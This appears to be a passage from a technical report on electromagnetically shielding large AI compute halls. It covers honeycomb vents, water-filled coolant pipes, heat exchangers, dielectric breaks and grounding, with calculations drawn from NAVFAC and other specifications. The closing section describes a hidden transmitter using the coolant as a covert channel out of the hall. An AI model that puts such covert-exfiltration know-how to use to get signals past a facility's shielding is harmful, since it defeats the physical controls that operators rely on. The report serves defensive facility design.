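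The datasheet doesn't list the panels' depth, so part of the gap may come from deeper cells. Better joints between cells, a better frame or a different test method could also contribute. Published values differ by more than 60 dB, so a designer can't rely on a formula or a catalog and needs a test of the actual panel. NAVFAC's TEMPEST specification requires a factory test, by default from 1 to 10 GHz, while its pulse specification requires vent tests only up to 1 GHz.

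Low-frequency magnetic fields are again an exception, because they pass through the thin metal of the honeycomb. ETS-Lindgren lists only 25 dB of shielding at 1 kHz for both steel and brass. At 20 kHz, it lists 120 dB for steel and 70 dB for brass. Even 70 dB is well above the TEMPEST specification's default requirement.

### What the 2026 specifications require

Both NAVFAC specifications require each tube to be at least five times as long as its diameter or, for a rectangular cell, its diagonal. A round tube of the minimum length attenuates signals far below cutoff by 160 dB, which leaves a margin for the effects of nearby cells and of frequencies closer to cutoff.

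The honeycomb sizes listed in the specifications don't fit this rule well. The cell sizes are 3.17, 4.76 and 6.35 mm and the depths are 12.7, 19.0 and 25.4 mm, which, paired in order, give a depth-to-cell-size ratio of only four to one. A panel with 6.35 mm cells can't meet the rule at any listed depth, so a designer has to choose narrower cells or specify a greater depth.

Each cell must be bonded electrically and mechanically to all its neighbors, since a gap between two strips would be a slot in the shield. The TEMPEST specification requires the manufacturer to weld or braze the honeycomb into its frame. The pulse specification requires a continuous weld around the edge where the frame meets the shield.

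Welding can melt the honeycomb, so NAVFAC requires heavy frames to carry the heat away. ETS-Lindgren advises keeping the joint between honeycomb and frame below 150 °C and welding in short, separated stretches. The welder must then fill the gaps after the metal cools to make the weld continuous.

A bad joint around the honeycomb panel can cancel the panel's benefit. Brewer estimates that leakage around a poorly installed 120 dB panel over a six-inch fan could limit the whole enclosure to about 20 dB of shielding at 100 MHz.

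NAVFAC's ban on conductors inside waveguides applies to every cell in the panel, so a louver and its motor have to be on the same side. ETS-Lindgren recommends a collar of rubber, canvas or wood where a metal duct meets the shield, to keep currents on the duct from reaching the wall.

The specifications also limit the pressure that air loses in the panel. The table compares these limits with ETS-Lindgren's typical figures, converted from inches of water:

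| Limit or product | At about 3 m/s | At about 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPEST specification, limit | 5 Pa | 12.5 Pa |
| Pulse specification, limit | none stated | 25 Pa |
| ETS-Lindgren, 4.76 mm cells | 6.2 Pa | 12.5 Pa |
| ETS-Lindgren, 3.18 mm cells | 8.7 Pa | 15 Pa |

Both products meet the pulse specification's limit, but both exceed the TEMPEST limit at 3 m/s. The TEMPEST specification also applies its 12.5 Pa limit at speeds up to 7.6 m/s, and the panel with wider cells reaches that pressure at about 5 m/s. To use these panels, a designer has to slow the air with a larger vent or get approval for a higher limit.

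Wider cells resist airflow much less. Pang and Chae (2017), in *Evaluation of Local Loss Coefficients for Different Waveguide-Below-Cutoff (WBC) Arrays*, simulated airflow through 30 mm cells in a 300 mm square duct. Their coefficient for hexagonal cells designed for 100 dB gives a pressure loss of about 0.8 Pa at 3 m/s, roughly an eighth of the loss in ETS-Lindgren's 4.76 mm cells. But 30 mm cells have a cutoff of about 6 GHz, so they can't shield a hall up to 10 GHz.

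In the same simulations, raising the shielding target from 80 to 140 dB, which requires a deeper panel, increased the air resistance of hexagonal cells by about 70 percent. Hexagonal cells had 11 to 16 percent less resistance than square cells designed for the same shielding.

### Dust and corrosion

Dust collects in the narrow cells of honeycomb vents. In *Medical EMI/RFI Shielded Waveguide Air Vents* (2026), ETS-Lindgren promotes panels of open aluminum channels as an alternative, claiming that honeycomb often clogs. This is a sales claim, but the company also sells honeycomb, so it has little reason to invent the problem.

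A partly blocked panel forces air through the remaining cells at a higher speed. By ETS-Lindgren's figures for 4.76 mm cells, doubling the speed from about 2 to 4 m/s raises the pressure loss from 3.7 to 8.7 Pa. NAVFAC's pulse specification requires access doors in the ductwork so that maintenance workers can reach the honeycomb.

Corrosion can also weaken the shielding by forming a poorly conducting layer between pieces of metal that need to touch. *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* warns that vibration, moving air, moisture and changing temperatures can make corrosion severe at a vent. It tells designers to prohibit radio-frequency gaskets and metals that react with each other in the vent assembly.

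Manufacturers are less strict about gaskets. ETS-Lindgren prefers soldering or welding but accepts Monel or tin-coated gaskets where neither is feasible, with fasteners no more than about 100 mm apart. For a hall that must stay shielded for many years, the handbook's rule is safer, since a weld has no contact surfaces to corrode. ETS-Lindgren also recommends brass honeycomb for humid places, although steel shields better against low-frequency magnetic fields.

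### What 15 megawatts of hot air would need

Suppose an AI hall removes most of its heat by liquid but leaves 15 MW in the air. Fans bring in outside air, which warms by 12 K and leaves through the opposite wall. The flow is the heat divided by the air's density, its specific heat and the temperature rise:

Q = 15,000,000 / (1.2 × 1,005 × 12) ≈ 1,040 cubic meters per second

At 3 m/s, this flow needs about 345 square meters of intake vents and the same area of exhaust vents. In the earlier example of a 100 by 50 by 8 meter hall, the vents would take up more than a quarter of the wall area.

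If each panel were 600 mm square, the hall would need about 1,900 of them, with about 20 million 6.35 mm cells in total. Their frames would add about 4.6 kilometers of welded joint. One badly bonded frame could leak more than all the others combined, and NAVFAC requires the final acceptance test to cover every honeycomb panel.

Fan power is a much smaller problem. The power needed to push air through a panel is the flow times the pressure loss, divided by the fan's efficiency. With 4.76 mm cells on both the intake and the exhaust and 60 percent efficient fans, the panels would add about 21 kW of fan power, less than 0.2 percent of the heat the air removes.

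A designer could therefore accept a higher air speed to save wall area. At about 5 m/s, the vent area would fall from 690 to about 410 square meters, and the extra fan power would rise to about 43 kW. The faster air would also make more noise, and it would exceed the TEMPEST pressure limit if the cells were any narrower. Letting the air warm by 24 K instead of 12 K would halve the airflow and the vent area, if the equipment could tolerate the hotter air.

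### Keeping the air inside the shield

The alternative is to recirculate the air. Fans inside the hall blow it through water-filled coils, and the water carries the heat out through the shield. Removing 15 MW with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 360 liters a second. With water moving at 2 m/s, the supply and return pipes need a combined opening of about 0.36 square meters, roughly 1/1,900 of the area the vents need with air moving at 3 m/s.

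Water lowers a tube's cutoff frequency, so a builder has to divide water pipes into narrower tubes than air would need. The divided pipes take up more space than plain ones, but the difference in area is large enough to allow for them. Recirculation also keeps outdoor dust and moisture away from the honeycomb and the computers.

The main drawback of recirculation is that the hall depends on pumps and coils as well as fans. The example hall holds about 40,000 cubic meters of air. If the water stopped flowing while the computers kept running, 15 MW would warm that air by 12 K in about 40 seconds, ignoring the heat the equipment and steel would absorb. An operator would need backup pumps or a way to shut the computers down quickly. Recirculation also rules out cooling the hall directly with outside air in cold weather.

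For a shielded hall whose air carries megawatts of heat, these drawbacks are probably easier to manage than hundreds of square meters of honeycomb. The hall would still need fresh air for the people working there. At 10 liters a second each, 20 people need 0.2 cubic meters a second, which a single 300 mm square vent can supply at just over 2 m/s.

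## Coolant pipes and the effect of water on cutoff

A metal tube full of water lets through frequencies about nine times lower than it would if it were full of air. A designer therefore has to either divide a water pipe into very narrow tubes or keep the hall's electromagnetic fields out of the water.

### Why water lowers the cutoff

Water molecules have a positive end and a negative end, and they turn to line up with an electric field. This response slows a radio wave down. Engineers describe it with the relative permittivity, ε, which is almost exactly 1 for air and about 80 for water at room temperature. A wave in water travels √ε times more slowly than in air, so its wavelength at any given frequency is √ε times shorter. The longest wavelength that fits in a tube depends only on the tube's width, so the cutoff frequency of a round tube falls by the same factor:

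fc = 175.8 / (D × √ε)

As before, fc is in gigahertz and D is the inside diameter in millimeters. The square root of 80 is about 8.9. Far below cutoff, water doesn't change the attenuation of a round tube, which is still 32 dB per diameter of length.

NAVFAC's pulse specification applies this rule and requires a cutoff 1.5 times the highest frequency the shield must block, which is 1.5 GHz for a shield that works up to 1 GHz. An air-filled tube has that cutoff at a diameter of 117 mm, which the specification rounds down to 100 mm for compressed air. For water, it requires an opening of less than 13.4 mm. That limit corresponds to a permittivity of about 76.5, the value for water at 30 °C. With water at 20 °C, the cutoff of a 13.4 mm tube is 1.47 GHz, and a tube five diameters long still provides nearly 120 dB of attenuation at 1 GHz.

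Product catalogs can mislead buyers by listing only the air-filled cutoff frequency. ETS-Lindgren's *Model Waveguide Feed-Throughs* (2026) lists pipe fittings for water, gas or air and gives one cutoff for each size, from 13.8 GHz at half an inch to 1.7 GHz at four inches. Its formula has no term for permittivity, so these values are for air. Water lowers the cutoffs for those two sizes to about 1.5 and 0.19 GHz. The datasheet also recommends a length of at least four diameters, and several of the larger fittings are exactly that long, which is too short for NAVFAC's five-diameter rule.

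A test on a dry pipe can mislead in the same way. The pulse specification requires a factory shielding test of at least one piping array from each vendor, but the clause doesn't mention filling the array with water. A 50 mm tube would pass easily at 1 GHz when dry, because its cutoff is 3.5 GHz. Filling it with water lowers the cutoff to 0.39 GHz, so it blocks very little at 1 GHz.

An experiment directly supports the factor of nine. To test whether radio could carry data along a liquid-filled drill pipe, Cote (2019), in *Downhole RF Communication*, put a small antenna at each end of a steel pipe about 102 mm across and measured how much signal got through. A pipe of this size has a calculated cutoff of 1.72 GHz when filled with air. With distilled water inside, the signal appeared at 193 MHz, from which Cote calculated a permittivity of 78.

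### Water absorbs as well

Water molecules lag behind a rapidly changing field and turn some of its energy into heat. The cutoff formula ignores this loss because it treats water as a perfect insulator. *Electromagnetic-radiation absorption of water* (Lunkenheimer, Emmert and colleagues, 2016) reports measurements of the loss from 100 MHz to 20 THz, with a large peak at about 20 GHz at room temperature.

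A complex permittivity describes both effects. Its real part sets the wavelength and its imaginary part sets the loss. Cote quotes a published formula for distilled water, with f in gigahertz and j as the square root of −1:

ε = 5.62 + 74.59 / (1 + j × f / 17.0)

Open water attenuates a signal by about 45 dB per meter at 1 GHz and 3,700 dB per meter at 10 GHz. One centimeter weakens a 10 GHz signal by 37 dB but a 1 GHz signal by less than half a decibel.

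To find the loss in a pipe of length L, a designer puts the complex permittivity into the general waveguide formula:

A = 8.69 × L × Re √((3.68 / D)² − (2πf / c)² × ε)

"Re" means the real part, and c is the speed of light. Lengths are in meters and f is in hertz. The table applies the formula to a pipe 200 mm across and 1 m long, which meets the five-diameter rule.

| Frequency | Full of air | Full of water, ignoring absorption | Full of water, with absorption |
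|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MHz | 160 dB | 138 dB | 138 dB |
| 120 MHz | 158 dB | 0 dB | 1 dB |
| 500 MHz | 132 dB | 0 dB | 11 dB |
| 1 GHz | 0 dB | 0 dB | 45 dB |
| 2 GHz | 0 dB | 0 dB | 177 dB |
| 10 GHz | 0 dB | 0 dB | about 3,700 dB |

The simple rule is accurate at low frequencies but greatly underestimates attenuation at high ones. This pipe provides less than 100 dB of attenuation only between about 75 MHz and 1.5 GHz. At 10 GHz, where the simple rule predicts that the signal passes freely, the water blocks it.

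A water-filled pipe leaks most at √1.5, or about 1.22, times its cutoff frequency, which is 120 MHz for a 200 mm pipe and 48 MHz for a 500 mm pipe. Closer to cutoff, the wave zigzags between the walls and so passes through more water per meter of pipe. At higher frequencies it travels more directly, but the water's absorption rises with the square of the frequency. The minimum loss per meter is inversely proportional to the square of the diameter, so wide pipes leak much more than narrow ones.

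Cote's measurements agree fairly well with this calculation. He found a total loss of 5.7 dB per meter at 225 MHz and attributed 4.7 dB of it to the water, and the formula above gives 4.3 dB. He tested only two lengths of water-filled pipe, and two points always fit a straight line, so the agreement is encouraging but not a strict test.

### The weak band of a narrow tube

The 13.4 mm diameter limit is not enough for a TEMPEST hall, which also has to block frequencies above 1 GHz, the upper limit of the pulse specification. A tube of that diameter and the minimum length of 67 mm works well up to 1 GHz but provides only about 16 dB of attenuation at 1.8 GHz. Its attenuation stays below 100 dB until about 6 GHz, where absorption is strong enough to make up the difference.

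Lengthening the tube solves this problem without narrowing it. The 13.4 mm tube attenuates signals by about 247 dB per meter at the frequency it blocks least, so it must be about 400 mm long to provide 100 dB.

That figure is for water at 20 °C, and warmer water absorbs less. *Boundary-Induced Embedded Eigenstate in a Single Resonator for Advanced Sensing* (2021) gives a permittivity formula that includes temperature, but one sign appears to be a misprint and has to be reversed to give sensible values. At 45 °C, the corrected formula gives a loss of 24 dB per meter at 1 GHz, about half the loss at 20 °C, so the tube would need to be nearly 700 mm long.

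Chip coolant is often a mixture of water and propylene glycol. Pure propylene glycol has a permittivity of roughly 30, so a simple average puts a mixture with 25 percent glycol at about 68, which would raise the cutoff by about 9 percent compared with pure water. Glycol molecules also turn more slowly than water molecules, which should move the absorption peak to a lower frequency and increase the loss around 1 GHz. Both changes would help the pipe block signals, but these are estimates, and a designer should measure the actual coolant at its working temperature.

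Dissolved salts add further loss by making the water conductive. A conductivity of 0.01 siemens per meter, typical of soft tap water, adds about 2 dB per meter, or 3 dB near the weakest frequency. This loss is useful over a long pipe but negligible over the short length inside a wall. Cote also tried water with 5 percent salt, which conducts several hundred times better, and detected almost no signal at the far end. He concluded that the brine had short-circuited his antenna, so the result doesn't show how much the brine itself absorbs.

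### Honeycomb inserts in liquid

Manufacturers sell honeycomb inserts that divide a wide pipe into narrow cells. Faust and Aloi studied these inserts because they needed to pass coolant into a shielded test chamber for liquid-cooled power electronics. They complain that suppliers give little information about how well the inserts sold for liquid-filled pipes work.

Their own measurements don't settle the matter, because both tubes they tested were full of air. They tested an open one-inch tube from 1 to 18 GHz and the tube with the honeycomb insert from 18 to 34 GHz, comparing the signal through each with the signal through a plain hole of the same nominal diameter. The open tube was slightly wider than its catalog size, which lowered its calculated cutoff from 6.9 to 6.5 GHz. Below about 6.3 GHz, too little signal came through for the instrument to measure accurately.

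Faust and Aloi left liquid-filled tubes to future work. They cite a 1984 study by McInerney and colleagues that measured tubes filled with various fluids. That study only went up to 7.5 GHz and treated an insert as if it had a single opening.

According to the formulas, the 25 GHz cutoff that Faust and Aloi measured for their insert would fall to about 2.8 GHz in water at 20 °C. A single cell, 25.4 mm deep, would provide about 23 dB of attenuation at 3.5 GHz, compared with 116 dB when dry. An insert designed for an air vent is therefore too shallow for a water pipe.

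### Keeping the field out of the pipe

All these calculations assume that a field from the hall has already entered the water. A closed metal piping system is meant to prevent this. Its metal wall is electrically continuous from the shield to the equipment it serves and back. The currents that the hall's fields drive on the pipe stay on its outer surface, as they do on any metal pipe welded to the shield. (These currents can cause other problems, which are a matter for grounding.) No field reaches the water, so none can leave the hall through it, and the pipe can be as wide as the cooling system requires.

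The pipe wall in effect becomes part of the shield, because the water is electrically outside the hall even where it runs through it. Every joint in the pipework therefore has to block electromagnetic leakage as well as a seam in the hall's wall does, however far the joint is from the penetration.

NAVFAC's TEMPEST specification requires closed metal piping for every pipe that enters through a waveguide. Joints must be welded, threaded, or flanged with radio-frequency gaskets. The specification also requires metal covers over large open pipes during maintenance.

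NAVFAC's pulse specification is stricter about the opening at the wall, requiring a cutoff of at least 1.5 GHz even where the piping inside is closed metal. A designer who follows it has to divide every large water pipe into narrow tubes.

### Half an inch or four inches

The Navy's 1988 handbook on shielded enclosures and NAVFAC's 2026 TEMPEST specification seem to disagree about when a pipe needs an insert. The handbook says that a pipe wider than half an inch (12.7 mm) may need one if the enclosure must attenuate signals at 10 GHz. The specification says so only for pipes wider than four inches (about 100 mm), although it calls for 60 dB of shielding up to 18 GHz.

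The half-inch figure makes sense for an air-filled tube. A tube of that diameter has a cutoff of 13.8 GHz and provides about 110 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz if it is five diameters long. The four-inch figure also makes sense for an air-filled tube, but only up to about 1 GHz. The pulse specification sets the same four-inch limit for air, so NAVFAC may have taken the figure from there.

Closed piping explains most of the difference. The handbook says that a pipe may not need an insert if its joints are welded, brazed, soldered or tightly threaded all the way to the equipment. The 2026 specification requires closed piping, so a 75 mm pipe that complies would probably qualify for the handbook's exception too. According to the handbook, drains and vents usually do need inserts because they open into the room after only a short run of pipe, and large sprinkler pipes usually need them because their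 joints typically have non-conducting gaskets.

The conflict matters when a pipe does not meet the closed-piping condition. A 75 mm water pipe with one bad joint has a cutoff of about 0.26 GHz, and the four-inch rule doesn't require an insert to block signals that enter at the joint. For a TEMPEST hall, it is safer to apply the four-inch threshold only to pipework that inspectors have shown to be closed. Neither figure works as a general size limit for open water pipes, since even a half-inch tube five diameters long shields poorly around 2 GHz when it is full of water.

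### Hoses, quick disconnects and plastic manifolds

Liquid-cooled servers rarely have metal pipe all the way to the chips. Flexible hoses usually connect each server to a manifold, the vertical pipe that distributes coolant within a rack, so that technicians can pull the server out for repair. The hoses attach to the manifold with quick disconnects, which are couplings that close automatically when separated.

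A rubber hose is almost transparent to radio waves, so the coolant inside it is exposed to the hall's fields. A plastic manifold exposes more coolant over a greater length. A quick disconnect may have a metal body, but rubber rings seal its moving parts, and the metal parts may not make good electrical contact around the whole joint. A metal braid over a hose would help only if it made electrical contact all the way around at both ends and kept that contact through years of handling.

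NAVFAC requires designers to convert non-conducting hoses to metal pipe before they reach the shield. This makes a proper waveguide possible at the wall, but it doesn't remove a field that entered the coolant upstream. If the metal pipe is wide enough, the field continues along it and out of the hall.

The narrow metal fittings at the ends of the hoses block part of the signal. A fitting with a 10 mm bore has a cutoff of nearly 2 GHz when filled with water, and if it is 50 mm long, it provides at least 100 dB of attenuation up to about 1.5 GHz. Attenuation is lowest near 2.4 GHz, at about 22 dB. A designer couldn't rely on thousands of these fittings, many of them shorter, in place of a tested penetration.

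### Where to put the heat exchanger

A coolant distribution unit contains pumps and a heat exchanger, which keeps the chip coolant separate from the building's water. If the unit is outside the shield, the chip coolant has to cross the wall, along with any field that entered through the hoses. If the unit is inside, only the building's water crosses. That water can stay in closed metal pipework from the wall to the heat exchanger and back, so it doesn't pass through hoses where a field could enter.

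The heat exchanger then has to act as part of the shield, because its metal plates separate coolant exposed to the hall's fields from water that isn't. Thin plates are enough at the frequencies that matter. At 100 MHz, the skin depth in stainless steel is about 0.043 mm, so a plate 0.4 mm thick absorbs about 80 dB, and reflection at its surfaces adds more. The plate absorbs less at lower frequencies, but only very wide pipes can carry waves at those frequencies.

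Some heat exchangers have rubber gaskets between the edges of their removable plates, and each gasket can leave a slot through which a field reaches the building's water. Brazed and fully welded exchangers have no such slots, but they are harder to clean. Elsewhere on the building-water side, flexible pump connectors, plastic flow meters, sight glasses and rubber-lined valves can also break the metal path.

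The exchanger's position inside the hall also matters:

| Position of the heat exchanger | Liquid that crosses the shield | Pipework that must be closed metal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the hall | Chip coolant | Everything as far as the chips, which hoses make impractical |
| Beside the racks | Building water | Long runs through the whole hall |
| Just inside the wall | Building water | A few meters |

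Placing the units beside the racks is convenient for the cooling system, but it lengthens the pipework that forms part of the shield. A 100 MW hall would need fifty 2 MW units, each with a supply and a return connection. If each connection had a valve between two flanges, the hall would have 200 flanged joints, and a bad gasket at any of them could let a field into the building's water.

For the shielding alone, a few large exchangers just inside the wall would be the better arrangement, because they would need far fewer critical joints and an inspector could reach all the joints in one place. But each exchanger would serve more computers, so a fault or contaminated coolant would affect a larger part of the hall.

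### Cooling 100 megawatts

Water that warms by 10 K absorbs about 42 kilojoules per liter. Removing 100 MW therefore takes:

100,000,000 / (4,186 × 10) ≈ 2,390 liters per second

At 2 m/s, one 13.4 mm tube carries about 0.28 liters per second. The hall needs about 8,500 such tubes for the supply and the same number for the return. Without inserts, six pipes 500 mm in diameter could carry the flow in each direction at about the same speed.

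The tubes take up more room than the plain pipes because of the metal between them. With 3 mm of metal between neighboring tubes, about 800 fit in the cross-section of a 500 mm pipe. The designer would need either 11 pipes of that size in each direction instead of six, or wider pipes where they pass through the wall. Many industrial heat exchangers already use bundles of long, narrow tubes welded into end plates.

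The tubes cause little pressure loss. Water flowing at 2 m/s loses about 4.4 kPa in a tube 400 mm long, including entrance and exit losses. For the supply and return together, pumps that are 70 percent efficient would need about 30 kW more power, or 0.03 percent of the heat the water removes.

Fouling is a greater concern. A layer of scale half a millimeter thick would reduce the open area of each tube by 14 percent and raise the pressure loss by about 40 percent at the same flow. Debris could block some tubes and force more water through the others. Neither would weaken the shielding, because a narrower tube has a higher cutoff, but the hall could lose cooling. Strainers upstream would catch most debris. Maintenance workers would need access to both ends of each bundle, and the cooling system would need enough spare capacity to run with one bundle shut down for cleaning.

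Draining a pipe changes which frequencies it carries. A 500 mm pipe full of air carries signals above 0.35 GHz, with no water to absorb them. Cote measured a loss of 0.33 dB per meter at 2.08 GHz in his air-filled steel pipe. At that rate, a signal would lose only 33 dB over 100 meters. If a worker opened a drained pipe inside the hall and left it uncovered, it would be a large hole in the shield.

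Narrow tubes protect against that mistake. When dry, a 13.4 mm tube five diameters long provides about 100 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz, although it gives no protection above its cutoff of 13.1 GHz. Narrow tubes also limit the effect of a bad joint elsewhere in the pipework. In a large hall, closed metal piping with the heat exchanger inside the shield should provide most of the protection. Tube bundles at the wall require about 30 kW of pumping power and are a reasonable second barrier if the operator can find room for them.

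## Dielectric breaks and the grounding of coolant pipes

Where a metal coolant pipe crosses the shield, it needs a continuous weld to the shield around its full circumference and a short section of plastic pipe just outside. The plastic section is a dielectric break, which interrupts the metal path along the pipe and so disconnects it electrically from the building. The pipe needs both the weld and the break because they stop different currents.

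### What the weld and the break each do

Fields in the hall drive high-frequency currents along the coolant pipe, and the weld between the pipe and the shield keeps those currents on the shield's inner side. A dielectric break can't replace the weld, because without the weld the currents would reach the short piece of metal pipe before the break and radiate from it.

The dielectric break keeps current that is already on the outer face of the shield from flowing away along the pipe. Some current always leaks through seams, doors and filters, and it creates small voltages between parts of that face. A continuous metal pipe would carry the current to a pump house or cooling tower, perhaps beyond the fence, and would also connect the shield to the ground at a second point.

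### Single-point grounding and ground loops

A shield needs a ground connection for safety. If a live wire touches the metal, a large current must flow back to the supply to trip a circuit breaker. Power filters also continuously leak a little current into the shield, which could raise the shield to a dangerous voltage if it had no path to ground.

In single-point grounding, the shield connects to ground at only one place. NAVFAC's TEMPEST specification requires a solid brass or bronze stud, 13 mm in diameter, as the grounding point for both the inside and the outside of the shield. It also recommends at least 25 mm of air between the shield and any building column that passes through the room, because a column touching the shield would be another ground connection.

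A second ground connection creates a ground loop. Two grounded points in a building are rarely at exactly the same voltage, so current flows between them through the shield. If the electrical ground and a buried cooling main differ by 1 volt, and the metal between them has a resistance of 0.1 ohms, 10 amperes flow across the shield and produce a voltage at every poor seam along the way. Signals can also leave by the extra path. NSA's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995) warns that a signal diverted into the ground system may return to its source through several branches and radiate from them.

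The same guidance recommends grounding equipment to an equipotential plane, a mass of bonded metal that stays at nearly the same voltage throughout, and treats single-point grounding as a fallback. Each piece of equipment connects to the plane through a lead no longer than a twentieth of the wavelength at the highest frequency of interest, or 1.5 meters at 10 MHz. This advice concerns the equipment's signal reference ground, so a hall could have an equipotential plane inside and still connect its shield to the building at one stud.

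Single-point grounding works only at low frequencies, and the usable range is smaller in a large hall. The steel floor and the ground beneath it act as a capacitor, which lets alternating current pass more easily as the frequency rises. In the earlier example of a 100 by 50 meter hall, a 10 mm insulating layer with a relative permittivity of 3 would give a capacitance of about 13 microfarads. Its impedance (opposition to alternating current) would be about 200 ohms at 60 Hz but only 1.2 ohms at 10 kHz. Above a few kilohertz, the floor would therefore be a second ground connection even if every pipe had a perfect break.

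### Where the rules put the break

NAVFAC's TEMPEST specification requires every pipe, vent, drain and duct to be electrically isolated outside the shield, within 51 mm of it. A section of non-conducting material at least 152 mm long meets the requirement. Another NAVFAC template sets the same distances for metal electrical conduits, "to prevent conduction of information from the shielded enclosure."

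The 51 mm limit keeps the exposed metal stub short. A stub of that length is a quarter of a wavelength at about 1.5 GHz, so it radiates poorly at much lower frequencies. The limit also means that a 400 mm bundle of the narrow tubes described in the previous section has to extend mostly into the hall, because only 51 mm of metal can project outside.

The ICD 705 specifications are much less definite. In them, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center states only that metallic penetrations may need countermeasures such as dielectric breaks or grounding when the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority recommends them. The specifications don't give a length or position for the break. NSA defines this authority as a US government employee, so a private AI company that follows ICD 705 may have nobody to make the recommendation.

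For military projects, NAVFAC's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) treats all metal that passes through the perimeter as a carrier of compromising emanations. Unless the project's TEMPEST review directs otherwise, a pipe needs either a non-conducting union just inside the wall or a ground wire.

| Document | Position of the break | Length | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPEST specification | Outside, within 51 mm of the shield | At least 152 mm | None stated |
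| ICD 705 specifications | Not stated | Not stated | Grounding |
| Military SCIF criteria, ordinary metal pipes | Inside, next to the wall | Not stated | Ground wire within 150 mm of the wall |
| Military SCIF criteria, air ducts | Inside, next to the wall | 50 to 150 mm | None stated |

For metal sprinkler pipes and refrigerant lines, the military criteria require the ground wire and don't offer a break.

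These defaults suit an ordinary SCIF, which has no continuous shield to weld a pipe to. In a shielded hall, either could cause an electromagnetic leak. A dielectric union inside the wall would interrupt the closed metal piping and expose the water to the hall's fields. A wire from the pipe to the building's ground would also ground the shield at a second point, because the pipe is part of the shield.

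A wire is also a poor ground at high frequencies. The criteria specify a copper wire about 5.2 mm in diameter. One meter of it has an inductance of roughly 1.1 microhenries, which gives an impedance of about 7 ohms at 1 MHz and 700 ohms at 100 MHz. A continuous weld avoids this added inductance because it needs no wire.

### Pipes that must also resist an electromagnetic pulse

The US Army Corps of Engineers describes dielectric breaks as a source of conflict between TEMPEST and pulse protection in *EMP and TEMPEST Protection Concepts*, another chapter of its 1990 pamphlet *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and Tempest Protection for Facilities*. Pulse engineers prefer continuous metal. The Corps tells designers to leave out non-conducting sections wherever they increase the threat from a pulse, such as in electrical conduit. A metal conduit shields the wires inside it, so a gap would let the pulse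 drive current into those wires.

A water pipe has no wires inside, so the conflict is smaller. The chapter calls for a weld all the way around each conductive utility line where it meets the shield, as TEMPEST practice does. When a pulse travels along the outdoor pipe toward the hall, the dielectric break may stop much of the current. If the voltage is high enough to arc across the plastic, the current reaches the weld and spreads over the outer face of the shield, as it would without a break.

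The pulse's field can also enter the water through the plastic, but narrow tubes at the wall can keep it from reaching the hall. The Corps evidently accepted breaks in some places, because its list of pulse-protection features includes dielectric inserts.

One pipe can therefore meet the requirements of both disciplines. From the hall outward, it would consist of closed metal piping, a bundle of narrow tubes welded to the shield, a metal stub no more than 51 mm long, at least 152 mm of plastic, and then the building's pipework.

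The plastic has to withstand the cooling system's pressure and temperature. Thick-walled PVC pipe 51 mm across can hold about 2,000 kPa at 20 °C, but PVC weakens as it warms. PVDF, a more heat-resistant plastic, can work at up to about 150 °C. Fire rules may require a protective covering around the plastic.

Later work can also restore the electrical path across the break, for example if someone adds a grounding wire across the gap or covers the pipe's insulation with a metal jacket that touches the metal on both sides.

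### How well a break works when the pipe is full

Plastic is an excellent insulator, but the water inside it conducts. For a gap of length L in a pipe with internal area A, the water's resistance and capacitance are:

R = L / (σ × A)

C = ε₀ × ε × A / L

Here σ is the water's conductivity, ε is its relative permittivity (about 80) and ε₀ is the permittivity of empty space, 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per meter. The capacitance matters because an alternating field can drive current through even poorly conducting water.

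A pipe 150 mm across has an internal area of 0.0177 square meters. With water at 10 microsiemens per centimeter (µS/cm), which MIRI gives as typical for coolant that goes directly to the chips, a 152 mm gap has a resistance of about 8,600 ohms. At 1,000 µS/cm, which building water with plenty of dissolved minerals can reach, the resistance is only about 86 ohms. The capacitance is roughly 80 picofarads in both cases. The table gives the combined impedance:

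| Frequency | Water at 10 µS/cm | Water at 1,000 µS/cm |
|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz | 8,600 ohms | 86 ohms |
| 100 kHz | 7,900 ohms | 86 ohms |
| 1 MHz | 1,900 ohms | 86 ohms |
| 10 MHz | 190 ohms | 79 ohms |

At low frequencies, a dielectric break is useful even when it's filled with the more conductive water. In the earlier ground loop, 1 volt drove 10 amperes through 0.1 ohms of metal. Adding the water's 86 ohms would reduce the current to about 12 milliamperes.

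The break reduces the current much less at high frequencies. If the rest of the path has an impedance of 100 ohms, the break would reduce the current at 10 MHz by about 7 dB with the purer water and 5 dB with the more conductive water. This calculation becomes unreliable above a few tens of megahertz because the gap is no longer short compared with the wavelength in water. The weld has to provide the shielding at these frequencies.

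A large hall also needs longer breaks. The 100 MW hall in the previous section uses 12 plain pipes, each 500 mm across. With water at 1,000 µS/cm, each 152 mm gap has a resistance of about 7.8 ohms, and the 12 gaps in parallel have a combined resistance of only 0.65 ohms. The same 1-volt difference would drive about 1.3 amperes through them. Raising the combined resistance to 10 ohms would require breaks about 2.4 meters long.

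Some TEMPEST designs require a minimum resistance of 1,000 to 15,000 ohms between the whole enclosure and the building. The 12 gaps together would have a resistance of only about 65 ohms, even with water at 10 µS/cm. A contractor who measured the resistance before filling the pipes would get a misleadingly high result.

Commercial fittings with short insulating gaps could provide less isolation. APC's *RF Pipe Penetrations (Waveguide Feed-Throughs)*, a supplier's catalog page, lists half-inch to four-inch waveguide fittings with dielectric unions to preserve single-point grounding. It gives the length of each waveguide but not of the insulation. Ordinary plumbing unions often have only a few millimeters of insulation. In a 100 mm pipe, water at 10 µS/cm has a resistance of about 380 ohms across a 3 mm gap, compared with 19,000 ohms across a 152 mm gap.

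### Using the coolant as a wire

Someone who hid a transmitter in a server could use the coolant itself to carry a signal. MIRI estimated in May 2026 that a column of coolant could carry hundreds of kilobits per second or more to a sensitive receiver. MIRI calculated this figure rather than measuring it, and describes it as an order-of-magnitude estimate that nobody has independently verified.

The calculation assumes a column 2 meters long with a cross-section of 1 square centimeter, filled with water at 10 µS/cm. Its resistance is about 20 million ohms. MIRI assumes that stray capacitance to nearby grounded metal limits the usable band to about 100 kHz. Random motion of charges in the water then produces about 200 microvolts of noise. A 10-millivolt signal is 50 times that voltage, or 2,500 times the noise power, and the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives:

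C = 100,000 × log₂(1 + 2,500) ≈ 1.1 million bits per second

MIRI reports 1.5 megabits per second, but its stated inputs give 1.1. The difference doesn't affect its conclusion, because MIRI treats hundreds of kilobits per second as the cautious end of the range.

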